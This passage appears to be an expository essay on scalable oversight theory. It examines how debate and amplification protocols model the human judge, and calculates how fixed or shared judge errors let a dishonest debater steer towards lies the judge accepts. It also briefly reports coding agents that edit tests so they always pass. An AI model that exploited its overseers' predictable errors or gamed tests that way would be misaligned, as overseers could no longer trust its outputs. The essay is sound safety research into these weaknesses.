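# How oversight protocols model the human judge, and what happens to their guarantees when the judge errs

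## What oversight protocols promise and how a judge can err

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Most proposals are protocols, or sets of rules for what the AI systems may do and how a person with limited time reaches a verdict. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a person decides who won. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining AI assistants' answers to easier ones. Computer scientists have proved theorems about several of these protocols. Every such theorem must represent the person as a mathematical object, so its practical value depends on how closely real people resemble that object.

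### A report that nobody can read in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) illustrates one of its theorems with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Suppose she gives the job to an AI agent, which returns a report of several hundred pages. The agent found 400 studies, excluded most of them for stated reasons, fitted a statistical model to the rest and reached a conclusion. An expert who spends half an hour on each study would need 200 hours just to check the screening (the numbers are only for illustration). Those hours would produce a single verdict, and a developer who wants to train the agent on such verdicts needs a great many.

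A judge needs to check more than the conclusion of an AI's work. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use the example of an AI agent doing quantitative social science. They point out that such a project contains many small decisions with several plausible answers, plus requirements that nobody thought to write down. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and build the report around the most surprising one, and every page could still look fine. Bad feedback is also harmful in itself. Li and colleagues note that coding agents in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass, and that in some cases the dishonesty spread to tasks unrelated to coding.

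Part of the difficulty is cost. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs which laws the company broke. An expert could check the answer, but that would cost too much for a single training label. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder case, in which the AI system is more capable than its supervisors and people may be unable to judge even its justification in reasonable time.

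A protocol is designed to keep the person's share of the work small. A second AI system searches the caffeine report for its weakest point, such as the exclusion of study 212. The two systems argue about that exclusion, and the person rules only on that dispute. The appeal, according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), is that the judge only has to decide between competing solutions, not solve the problem, which saves human time, typically one of the most expensive resources involved.

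### The judge as an oracle

The theory's vocabulary comes from interactive proofs, a part of computer science that studies how a weak *verifier* can check the claims of a powerful and untrusted *prover*. In debate, the two debaters are the provers. The verifier is the procedure that applies the rules, queries the judge when a human opinion is required, and returns the outcome.

In the mathematics, the judge is an *oracle* O, a black box that takes in a question and returns an answer, yes or no in the simplest case. The researcher's plan for the caffeine review is a procedure M. Some of its steps, like running the regression, are mechanical. At steps that need judgment, M sends O a question such as "does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?" The notation $M^O(x)$ stands for M's output on the problem x when O answers all its questions. For the caffeine review, that is the conclusion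 the researcher would reach if a human rater looked at all 400 studies. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment as a black box of this kind.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so many of the models let O be random. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, O draws an independent answer each time it gets a question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human as a function $H: X \to \Delta Y$, which maps each question in X to a probability distribution over the answers in Y.

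A good protocol has two properties. *Completeness* means that if x is true, a prover who defends it honestly gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3, whatever the other side does. *Soundness* means that if x is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 1/3, whatever its defender does. In debate, soundness also depends on the opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the dishonest defender use any strategy and unlimited computing time, but their definition assumes that the opponent plays honestly.

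The values 2/3 and 1/3 are conventional. Any fixed gap around one half would work, because the verifier can run the whole protocol several times and take the majority outcome. Eleven runs reduce an error rate of one third to about 12%, and 101 runs reduce it to below one in a thousand (own calculation). This works only if errors are independent across runs.

Nobody can write down the function that a human judge computes, so a proof about such a protocol has to *relativize*, meaning that it has to hold for any oracle. *Affine Relativization*, a paper on the limits of proof techniques in complexity theory, explains that a relativizing statement stays true when ordinary computers gain access to an arbitrary oracle. Several famous theorems about interactive proofs do not relativize, including the theorem that one untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of anything computable with a polynomial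 amount of memory. These failures are a large part of why the theory turned to two competing provers.

A guarantee that holds for any oracle O also holds for a bad one. If O is a rater who approves every study with a large sample, the theorem still holds, and the protocol returns, with the promised probability, the conclusion that follows from those approvals.

### Computing $M^O$ and $M^O$ being right

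In the formal definitions of completeness and soundness, a claim counts as true when $M^O$ accepts it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that earlier formal analyses of both debate and single-prover protocols treat the human judgments as defining what is correct. The theorems therefore establish that the protocol returns what $M^O$ would have returned. They assume, but do not prove, that $M^O$ returns the truth or something safe to act on.

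Irving describes the division in almost these terms. The complexity theory of debate assumes a procedure M that can query a human oracle. Running M in full would give a safe answer but is impractical, so we need a protocol that skips steps. The protocol deals only with the skipping. Buhl and colleagues build the same split into their safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to deploy. They argue first that a well-trained debater's outputs match slightly perturbed outputs of M, and separately that for most tasks all such outputs of M are true. They need both steps because nobody can compare the debater's answers with the truth directly, which is why scalable oversight is needed.

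The two steps also call for different evidence. Buhl and colleagues ask for a mathematical proof that the protocol matches M, but they can ask only for experiments to show that the human answers that go into M are accurate. One example is trial debates in mathematics, where a known right answer exists, though they concede that success there may not carry over to fields without one. They expect good human input to be among the most challenging parts of the argument, which seems right, since proving more theorems of the usual kind would not supply it.

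$M^O$ can go wrong even when the judge makes no mistakes. One worry Buhl and colleagues raise is equivocation. If the caffeine report uses "learning" to mean exam results in one sub-claim and recall of word lists in another, a judge who sees one sub-claim at a time could answer each one correctly, and the combined argument would still be invalid.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the debaters access to O, and they interpret this access as a trained model's ability to predict what a human would answer. An honest debater in the theorem's sense is therefore one who reports O's answers faithfully, even when those answers are wrong. Suppose study 212 has a flaw that the debater can see and that human raters reliably miss. If M asks O whether the study is flawed, the debater wins by calling the study sound. The designer of M might avoid this by having M ask about the study in some other way.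 Irving says M has to sample often enough to overcome random noise in the human answers and find different questions where people are systematically wrong, which he calls "a lot to ask of M".

### Errors that repetition removes, and errors that it does not

Whether asking again corrects a judge's mistake depends on the kind of mistake. A rater who misreads a table today but would read it correctly tomorrow contributes *fresh noise*, an error that arises anew each time someone asks, so asking again helps. A rater who believes that it does no harm when a third of the participants drop out of a trial makes a *fixed error*, and she will give the same wrong answer every time she is asked the same question. If other raters don't share her belief, a second rater will often correct the error. If most of them do share it, the error is *systematic*, and a debater trained on thousands of verdicts has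 ample opportunity to discover and exploit it.

In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley suggests a rough way to sort a judge's errors by cause. Some pressures on a judge, he writes, tend to produce mostly random errors, whereas manipulation, such as flattery, may produce directed and predictable ones. An AI system that gains by winning can exploit the errors it can predict, but not the random ones. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those that arise when a claim plays on human biases or emotions.

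A majority vote shows how differently these errors behave. Let n judges, n odd, vote independently on a question that each of them gets wrong with probability p. The vote is wrong when more than half of them are:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If eleven judges each err independently 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 1.2% of the time. If a question misleads 70% of judges, perhaps because the flawed study has an unusually well-written methods section, the same vote is wrong about 92% of the time. The table below (own calculation) adds a larger panel and a mixed workload in which nine in ten questions are ordinary and one in ten is misleading.

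| Judges voting | Error on an ordinary question (p = 20%) | Error on a misleading question (p = 70%) | Average error on the mixed workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 92% | 10.3% |
| 101 | below 0.001% | above 99.99% | 10.0% |

Voting cuts the average error from 25% to about 10%, as the last column shows, but it increases the error on misleading questions, which account for almost all of what remains. Voting therefore helps if questions arrive at random. It does harm if a debater can steer the dispute towards the misleading tenth, where the chance of getting away with a false claim rises from 70% to 92%. The calculation also assumes that the judges err independently. If one person always makes the same errors, asking her eleven times leaves the error rate at 20%.

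Repetition causes a different problem in protocols that reject a claim after a single failed check, where even harmless-looking noise lowers completeness, the probability that a true claim is accepted. Zhang and colleagues study such a protocol, in which a person checks details of one AI system's argument. Unlike the oracle models, theirs defines the truth of a claim independently of the human, who may carry out a check wrongly. Suppose that a correctly executed check exposes a false claim a quarter of the time and that the person executes each check correctly 95% of the time. If acceptance requires ten passes in a row, their bounds let a false claim through at most 6.6% of the time, but guarantee acceptance of a true and well-defended claim only about 60% of the time. With twenty checks, the figures fall to 0.4% and 36% (own calculations from their formulas).

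One can also assume that the judge makes a limited number of mistakes, of any kind, and that nobody knows which questions they affect. In Irving's formulation, the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. This assumption is attractive because it covers systematic errors as well as fixed ones, but much depends on μ. If μ is uniform over a million possible questions and ε is 1%, the judge can be wrong on up to 10,000 of them, which could include all 400 on which the caffeine report rests.

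In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) instead measure the fraction of wrong answers among those that one particular computation uses. At 1%, the judge could be wrong on no more than four of the 400 studies, which is a much stronger assumption about the judge. Because people are error-prone, they think it natural to want a conclusion that survives a few wrong answers. They suggest that many tasks could be made to tolerate such errors by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority. The vote above supports their suggestion for fresh noise and for errors peculiar to one rater. If most raters share an error, asking more people would not help, and rephrasing would help only if the new wording no longer misled them.

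## An error-free judge in the 2018 debate theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that introduced AI debate, contains a theorem about a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake. The theorem models the human judge as an algorithm and shows that two competing debaters can greatly extend the range of problems it can solve. Much of the later theory tries to keep this result without assuming an infallible judge.

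### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to win as often as possible. After training, users can skip the debate and just use the opening answer.

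The paper's running example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bali wins. The debaters don't list every advantage of every destination, and Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because a debater who abandons an argument loses. The debate therefore follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go professionals gives an amateur some idea of who is better.

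All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think experiments have to settle whether it holds in each setting. The theorem shows what debate could achieve if refutations always worked on the judge.

### From P to PSPACE

Let H be an algorithm that reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. It runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the statement's length. Which questions H can settle depends on how many statements the debaters make before it returns its answer.

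| Statements before the verdict | What H settles | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P |
| 1 | $\exists x.\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| 2 | $\exists x\, \forall y.\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| n (fixed) | $\exists x_0 \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ | $\Sigma_n$P |
| growing polynomially with the question | the same, with more alternations | PSPACE |

In the top row, H answers the question q unaided, which covers the problems that a computer can solve quickly. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a model copies human answers and cannot go beyond them. In the next row, an AI system supplies a supporting fact x, and H only checks it. For example, finding a factor of a large number is hard, but checking a proposed factor takes one division. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP, and the paper compares this row to reinforcement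 learning in which a person scores the results.

The third row adds an opponent. Alice picks x, Bob sees it and picks y, and H rules. Alice can force a win exactly when *there is* an x that wins *for all* replies y. In the holiday example, that x is a destination the judge prefers to every alternative Bob could name. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. The proof takes two lines because it uses a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be put in this alternating form. Optimal debaters make the "there is" and "for all" choices in turn, and H evaluates what is left at the end.

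The wording of the theorem matters for anyone who wants to apply it to people. For any problem in PSPACE, it states, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" that makes debate work. The designer picks H to suit the problem: for Go, an H that knows the rules and can count the score. A human judge comes with whatever habits of judgment she has. Irving and colleagues are open about the distance between the two. They call the complexity results "analogies only" and list among the omissions that their judges are "limited but free of error" and that their debaters have unlimited computing power. (Later protocols drop the assumption about computing power.)

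### Counting primes by checking one number

One of the paper's examples is counting the primes up to $2^n$. Testing whether a single number is prime is easy, but there are $2^n$ numbers, and even the best known counting method takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half-count must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on until a single number remains, which H tests.

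Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16 (own example). There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Her counts for the two halves of the range must add up to seven, so at least one must be wrong. She claims four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob disputes the second count. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second count. After two more splits, she is claiming that 15 is prime. H finds that it isn't, and Alice loses. For numbers up to $2^{100}$, the game takes about a hundred splits, but H still has to do only some additions and one primality test.

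Now suppose H makes a single fixed error and judges 15 to be prime. If Alice answers seven, Bob can trace the lie correctly through every split, but H will side with Alice at the end. The true answer, six, now loses, because Bob can keep disputing the range that contains 15 until Alice has to say that 15 is not prime, and H rules against her. Optimal play therefore yields seven, the number of integers that H judges to be prime, and in that sense the theorem still holds.

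A small error rate can make that answer badly wrong. Suppose H misclassifies 1% of primes and 1% of non-primes. About one number in 68 below $2^{100}$ is prime, so for every 100 primes, H misses one and mistakes about 67 non-primes for primes. The winning count is therefore about two-thirds too high (own calculation).

### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

In the prime debate, each lie leads to one decisive check. In many real arguments, a falsehood can be exposed in several ways, which changes the odds a great deal. Suppose Alice has N possible false openings, Bob has k valid refutations of each, and the judge wrongly rejects any given refutation with probability e. Suppose also that these errors are fixed, meaning they are drawn at random once, before the debate begins.

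An opening is safe for Alice if the judge rejects all k refutations of it. With independent errors, this has probability $e^k$. The chance that at least one of the N openings is safe is therefore

$$P(\text{some false opening wins}) = 1-(1-e^k)^N.$$

For a judge who is wrong about 1% of refutations, the formula gives the following values (own calculation).

| Valid refutations per opening | 1 false opening | 1,000 false openings | 1,000,000 false openings |
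|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.996% | practically 100% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9.5% | practically 100% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

Each additional refutation offsets a hundredfold increase in the number of openings. This helps debate on questions where a lie contradicts many things the judge can check. But the number of possible openings grows exponentially with their length, so debate on questions that permit long, detailed answers works only if lies are correspondingly easy to refute.

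If the judge's errors are instead random and independent, so that she misjudges any single debate 1% of the time, Alice gains nothing by searching for a good opening. Each one wins 1% of the time, and a best-of-three rule reduces this to about 0.03%. A spot check would not distinguish the two judges, because both get 99% of the debates right if an examiner draws false openings at random and each has one refutation. But against the judge with fixed errors, a debater who can work out her verdicts in advance will almost certainly find an opening among the thousand that wins every time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on human judges, similarly warns that a study with randomly chosen debaters might suggest that honesty wins and miss the lies that practised debaters would learn.

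The 0.1% in the bottom row also assumes that the judge errs independently on each refutation. If all three refutations contradict the same mistaken belief, she will reject all three, and they are no better than one. Suppose that one opening in a thousand concerns a subject on which she rejects every refutation. Alice's chance of having a winning lie among 1,000 openings is then at least 63%, however many refutations Bob has (own calculation).

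Research on game-playing programs gives some reason to doubt that a longer debate would cancel out these errors. Such a program looks a few moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards on the assumption that both sides choose their best moves. The formula above describes two steps of that process, since Bob needs one refutation that works and Alice needs one opening against which no refutation works. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that on infinitely many game trees, looking further ahead with independent errors in the estimates makes the choice "more and more random" unless the search reaches the end of the game.

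Nau measured this effect in simulations in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983). In one artificial game, six moves long with six options at each move, a program had to tell a winning move from a losing one. It chose correctly 61.9% of the time when it looked one move ahead, but 56.5% when it looked four moves ahead. In a second game, where neighbouring positions had similar strength, accuracy rose from 98.5% to 99.9%. Nau suspected that this similarity helps explain why chess programs play better when they look further ahead.

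The judge's verdict on an unfinished argument corresponds to the program's estimate. Extra rounds are safe if they lead to a statement she can reliably settle, but they may do harm if the debate runs out of turns first. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for her opinion after each statement, which would catch some of these cases. If she is still switching to whoever spoke last at the end of the debate, the method isn't working. This check would not catch a judge who is consistently wrong.

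### Handwritten digits and a very fallible judge

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues also report an experiment with a judge that often errs. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to identify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, or four in a harder version. It identifies 59.4% of the images correctly with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

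Two debaters see the whole image, and one argues for the true digit while the other argues for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to the judge. They can choose misleading pixels but cannot misreport them. The debater whose digit gets the higher score from the judge wins. A search program, not a trained network, plays both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge's scores. It comes close to the all-knowing debater of the theorem, so the experiment is a reasonable small test of steering.

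| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change the lie | Honest wins, liar commits to one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Most of the gain depends on *precommitment*, the rule that the liar must name the false digit before the first pixel appears. Without this rule, any wrong guess by the judge counts as a win for the liar, who can start by suggesting a 3 and end with an 8. Moving last also helps. In the four-pixel game without precommitment, the honest player wins 68.4% of the time when moving second and 51.0% when moving first.

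Precommitment has a counterpart in debates about text. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. If Alice says that the *first* mistake is in a particular lemma, she cannot later claim an earlier mistake, and Bob can narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to check that inference without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues admit that this will leave readers uneasy, and that only trials with people can show whether it works.

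Even with precommitment, the liar in the MNIST debates could pick any of nine false digits. The program tried all nine and counted a win if any of them succeeded, so the 11.1% failure rate in the six-pixel game is the share of images on which at least one lie worked. The nine lies had far from equal chances. Successful lies in debate concentrate on 8 and 9, and it is particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels are spread fairly widely over the digits. If all nine lies had been independent and equally likely to work, each would have succeeded only about 1.3% of the time (own calculation).

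Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules of the game cause this. To prove that a digit is not an 8, an honest debater would want to show a black spot where the 8 would have a white stroke, but the rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, which are never black. In the steering formula, k is close to zero for these lies because no allowed move refutes them. Debate removed most of the judge's errors but left a group that the honest debater could not contest. A wider choice of evidence would probably help more here than a somewhat better judge.

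Later experiments used text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a line of work in which the debaters can see a passage hidden from the judge. It also describes a later extension to mathematics, coding and logic, where debate had a smaller advantage over hearing from a single AI adviser.

### Belief bias and the threshold of judge quality

People usually have opinions before a debate begins, unlike the digit judge, and Irving and colleagues put this first among their reasons to worry. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's best refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. For example, the rater in the caffeine review sees no harm in a third of the participants dropping out, so she will still call the study sound however often Bob points to the dropouts. Psychologists use the term *belief bias*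 for the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's prior beliefs rather than by its logic. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the general point that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

Irving and colleagues reply that, according to the PSPACE argument, there is some threshold of judge performance above which debate is limited only by the debaters' abilities. They leave open whether people are above it. The inference seems too quick, because the theorem covers only a judge who makes no errors, and it does not follow that a judge who makes a few errors gets most of the benefit. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is more cautious. It describes debate as an amplifier that would correct a strong judge's biases and magnify a weak judge's, but it calls the threshold "only intuition" and warns that the region between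 strong and weak judges could be very large, or that the threshold could differ from question to question.

The steering calculation suggests that the threshold will depend on how many refutations each lie has, as well as on the judge's error rate. A judge who is wrong about 1% of refutations is nearly certain to lose to a skilled liar when each of 1,000 lies has one refutation, and nearly certain not to when each has three.

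Some recent evidence suggests a gradual trade-off between judge quality and debate length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on models trained with feedback from an AI judge. With a deliberately weakened judge, an exchange of one argument and one critique became much less robust. Adding a rebuttal restored accuracy to nearly the level the normal judge reached without one. However, agreement between the weakened judge's verdicts and the truth still declined about as fast as it had under the normal judge with the shorter exchange, and it started from a lower point.

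Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies if people turn out to be below the threshold. One is a majority vote of several judges, which helps only with errors they don't share. Another is to find the better judges and give them more weight. The 2018 paper cites psychologists who could partly predict belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Training might help, and so might better instructions, since people score higher on some science tests when they are asked what is known rather than what they believe. Some studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another found no effect.

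The remaining suggestion is to learn which questions judges cannot confidently decide and to treat those separately. This looks like the most valuable suggestion against a debater who steers the debate, because it targets the questions where lies succeed rather than the judge's average accuracy. It is also hard to carry out, since somebody has to find those questions before the debaters do. Irving and colleagues expect optimal debaters to try to influence the judge's biases as well, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and would be dangerous otherwise.

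A judge can also err because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater doesn't know about and so can't correct. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal trial in which two experts debated whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding but never found out about it. In a second trial, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. The theorem's debaters don't have this problem, because they have unlimited computing power and can work out H's verdict on any statement before making it.

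### A verdict that depends on about twenty bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the input and the debaters' messages, to reach the right verdict. For an input of n bits, reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length. Conversely, every problem a judge can decide by reading that few bits is in PSPACE/poly.

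*Cross-examination* lets the judge read only a few bits. Alice writes out an entire computation, with every intermediate value, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output Alice claims for that step and the step's two inputs, then checks whether the output follows. For a computation of s steps this takes $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, whatever the complexity of the problem. That is slightly low, because the pointer has to identify a step of the computation, not a bit of the input. If the number of steps is the square of the input length, the same formula gives about 43 bits, which is still a tiny part of the transcript. Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely reduces the number of queries. If the answer depends on all n bits of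 the input, the judge still needs at least log n − 3 queries to be right two-thirds of the time.

The judge in this result reads every bit correctly. Suppose she misreads each bit independently with a probability of 1%, and Alice's transcript of a million steps contains exactly one false step, which Bob points to. If the judge misreads any of the 20 bits of his pointer, she looks at the wrong step, finds no error, and rules for Alice. This happens about 18% of the time, and mistakes in reading the three values can raise Alice's chance of winning to about 21%. If every step of the transcript is correct, a misread pointer does not affect the ruling. Only mistakes in reading the three values can then make Alice lose, with a probability of about 3% (own calculations). The misreadings therefore weaken soundness far more than completeness.

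If the judge's errors are independent each time she reads a bit, she can make them less likely to matter by reading every bit three times and going with the majority. This raises the number of readings from 23 to 69, which is still small, and lowers the chance that she gets any bit wrong to about 0.7% (own calculation).

Fixed errors are harder to deal with. When people judge arguments, a step is more like the question "does this conclusion follow from these two findings?" than a logic gate. Suppose the judge always accepts a certain kind of bad inference. Alice can write a transcript that is correct except for one such inference, placed where the conclusion depends on it. Bob can point to the inference, but the judge will approve it even if she reads it three times. Someone who had read more of the transcript might have noticed that the result clashed with something else, but the protocol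 saves the judge time by not having her read the rest. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists the effect of human judgments on the query budget among its open problems, along with debaters of limited computing power.

An older result spreads the risk more evenly. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, showed that a judge can decide any PSPACE debate with high probability by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. This count covers only the bits of the debate, not those of the question, so the result does not contradict the log n minimum. The debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, which spreads each move over many bits, and the judge randomly chooses which bits to read only after the debate is over. A liar therefore cannot know which bits she will read, and a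 misread bit spoils only one sample, and she can take as many samples as she likes. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later made such debates much shorter.

A drawback of this form is that the transcript becomes a string of code symbols, which a person could not follow as an argument. The code also protects only against errors in reading the transcript. If the rule for deciding who won accepts a bad inference, a judge who applies it to random samples will, with high probability, accept the inference too.

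## A human consulted many times in amplification

A debate ends with one human verdict on one small dispute. In amplification, a person (or a model that stands in for her) answers hundreds of questions, and the final answer may depend on every reply. She can therefore make the result wrong through ordinary carelessness, even with no debater to exploit it.

### A person with a team of assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method for training a model X with the help of a human expert H. Suppose H has to decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. She asks one copy of X which design costs less, asks other copies about usefulness and risks, and then uses their replies to write her own answer. The notation $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ refers to this team of H and the copies of X. X learns to predict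 the team's answers, and the improved X assists H in the next round.

At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. X soon learns the answers that H can give unaided. H then uses X's answers to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. Each round breaks a question down by only one level. The copies of X that assist H don't have to be very useful. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from the team.

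The objective is defined only by how H picks sub-questions and combines the replies, with no outside standard for a good answer. These choices include value judgments, such as how much disruption a cheaper line would justify. H therefore has a larger job than the oracle O in the debate theorems, which only answers questions from a procedure M that the designer wrote. H makes up the procedure as she goes, so she can ask the wrong sub-questions or combine correct replies badly, as well as get a simple question wrong.

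### Humans consulting humans

In 2016, Christiano described the ideal version of this process and named it HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what she would say if she had the same machine. With a limited number of levels, the definition is

$$\mathrm{HCH}_0(Q)=H(Q),\qquad \mathrm{HCH}_{n+1}(Q)=H(Q;\,\mathrm{HCH}_n),$$

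where $H(Q;\,\mathrm{HCH}_n)$ is H's answer to Q when she can put sub-questions to $\mathrm{HCH}_n$. The result is a tree with the same person at every node, and each copy sees only her own question and the replies to it.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human H answering a question with access to a model M, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation ever became perfect, M would equal Amp(M), the property that defines HCH. Christiano and colleagues say only that, if all goes well, training produces a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

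Christiano offered HCH as his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, and added that it had plenty of problems. One is that the definition is built from copies of H, so it includes H's mistakes. If H, like the rater in the caffeine review, sees no harm in a high dropout rate, neither does any copy of her in the tree.

### The stand-in for the human never made a mistake

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human, H, with a hand-written algorithm and tested the method on five artificial problems. In one of them, a rule σ shuffles up to 64 items, and the question is where an item x ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, the algorithm asks X where x is after ten, and then where an item starting from that position would be after ten more. If a question is about a single shuffle, which makes it "primitive", the algorithm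 gets the correct answer from the data without consulting X.

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. Training on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, because learning how to split a problem is easier than learning how to solve it. To reduce the calls further, a second network, H′, learned to predict the algorithm's choices and replaced it during most of the training.

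The many errors in these experiments all came from the networks, and the algorithm had some defences against them. In a task that involved finding the shortest route through a graph, it asked X for the first stop on the route and checked whether that stop was next to the starting point. If the replies were inconsistent, it returned a question mark. The algorithm itself made no mistakes, so the experiments made no provision for them.

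A small error rate would have mattered. Working out the answer for 63 shuffles in full takes 31 steps in which the algorithm splits a question and combines the replies. If it made random errors on 1% of those steps, the full calculation would be right only about 73% of the time (own calculation). Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also don't show how much human error the method can tolerate.

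### How errors add up in a tree

Consider a tree in which every question has three sub-questions, with five levels below the root. It contains $1+3+9+27+81+243=364$ calls to the human. Suppose that each call goes wrong independently with probability 1%, and that every call has to be right for the final answer to be right. The chance of success is

$$0.99^{364}\approx 2.6\%.$$

If each node uses the majority answer of three people, its error rate falls from $p$ to $3p^2-2p^3$, or from 1% to about 0.03%, and the whole tree is right about 90% of the time. This requires 1,092 calls if the three people at a node all read the same replies from the level below.

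The three could also each collect their own replies, so that a mistake lower down reaches only one of them. The tree would then be right about 99.96% of the time and would need roughly 200,000 calls (own calculations). Computer engineers use this kind of redundancy to make long calculations reliable. It would solve the problem here too if human errors were always independent.

The gain disappears when the copies make the same mistakes. In the table (own calculation), each copy is still wrong 1% of the time, but on some questions they are all wrong together.

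| Share of errors that all copies make together | One answer per question | Majority of three | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 90% | 100% |
| One in ten | 2.6% | 64% | 69% |
| Half | 2.6% | 16% | 16% |
| All | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The figures are the chances that the whole tree is right. Even if the copies share only one in ten of their errors, no amount of voting raises that chance above 69%. In HCH all the copies are the same person, so they probably share many more of their errors.

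The table spreads the shared errors evenly over the questions, but a mistaken belief would produce clusters of errors. The tree would handle a review of short laboratory trials well, because hardly anyone drops out of those. In a review of year-long trials, it could get dozens of nodes wrong, and every copy would agree on the wrong answers.

Requiring all 364 answers to be right is also strict. If each person could still reach the right conclusion when one of three replies was wrong, and errors were independent, the root answer would be wrong only slightly more than 1% of the time at any depth (own calculation). An argument's *stability*, meaning how well it tolerates errors in its parts, can therefore matter more than its size.

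### Reliability amplification

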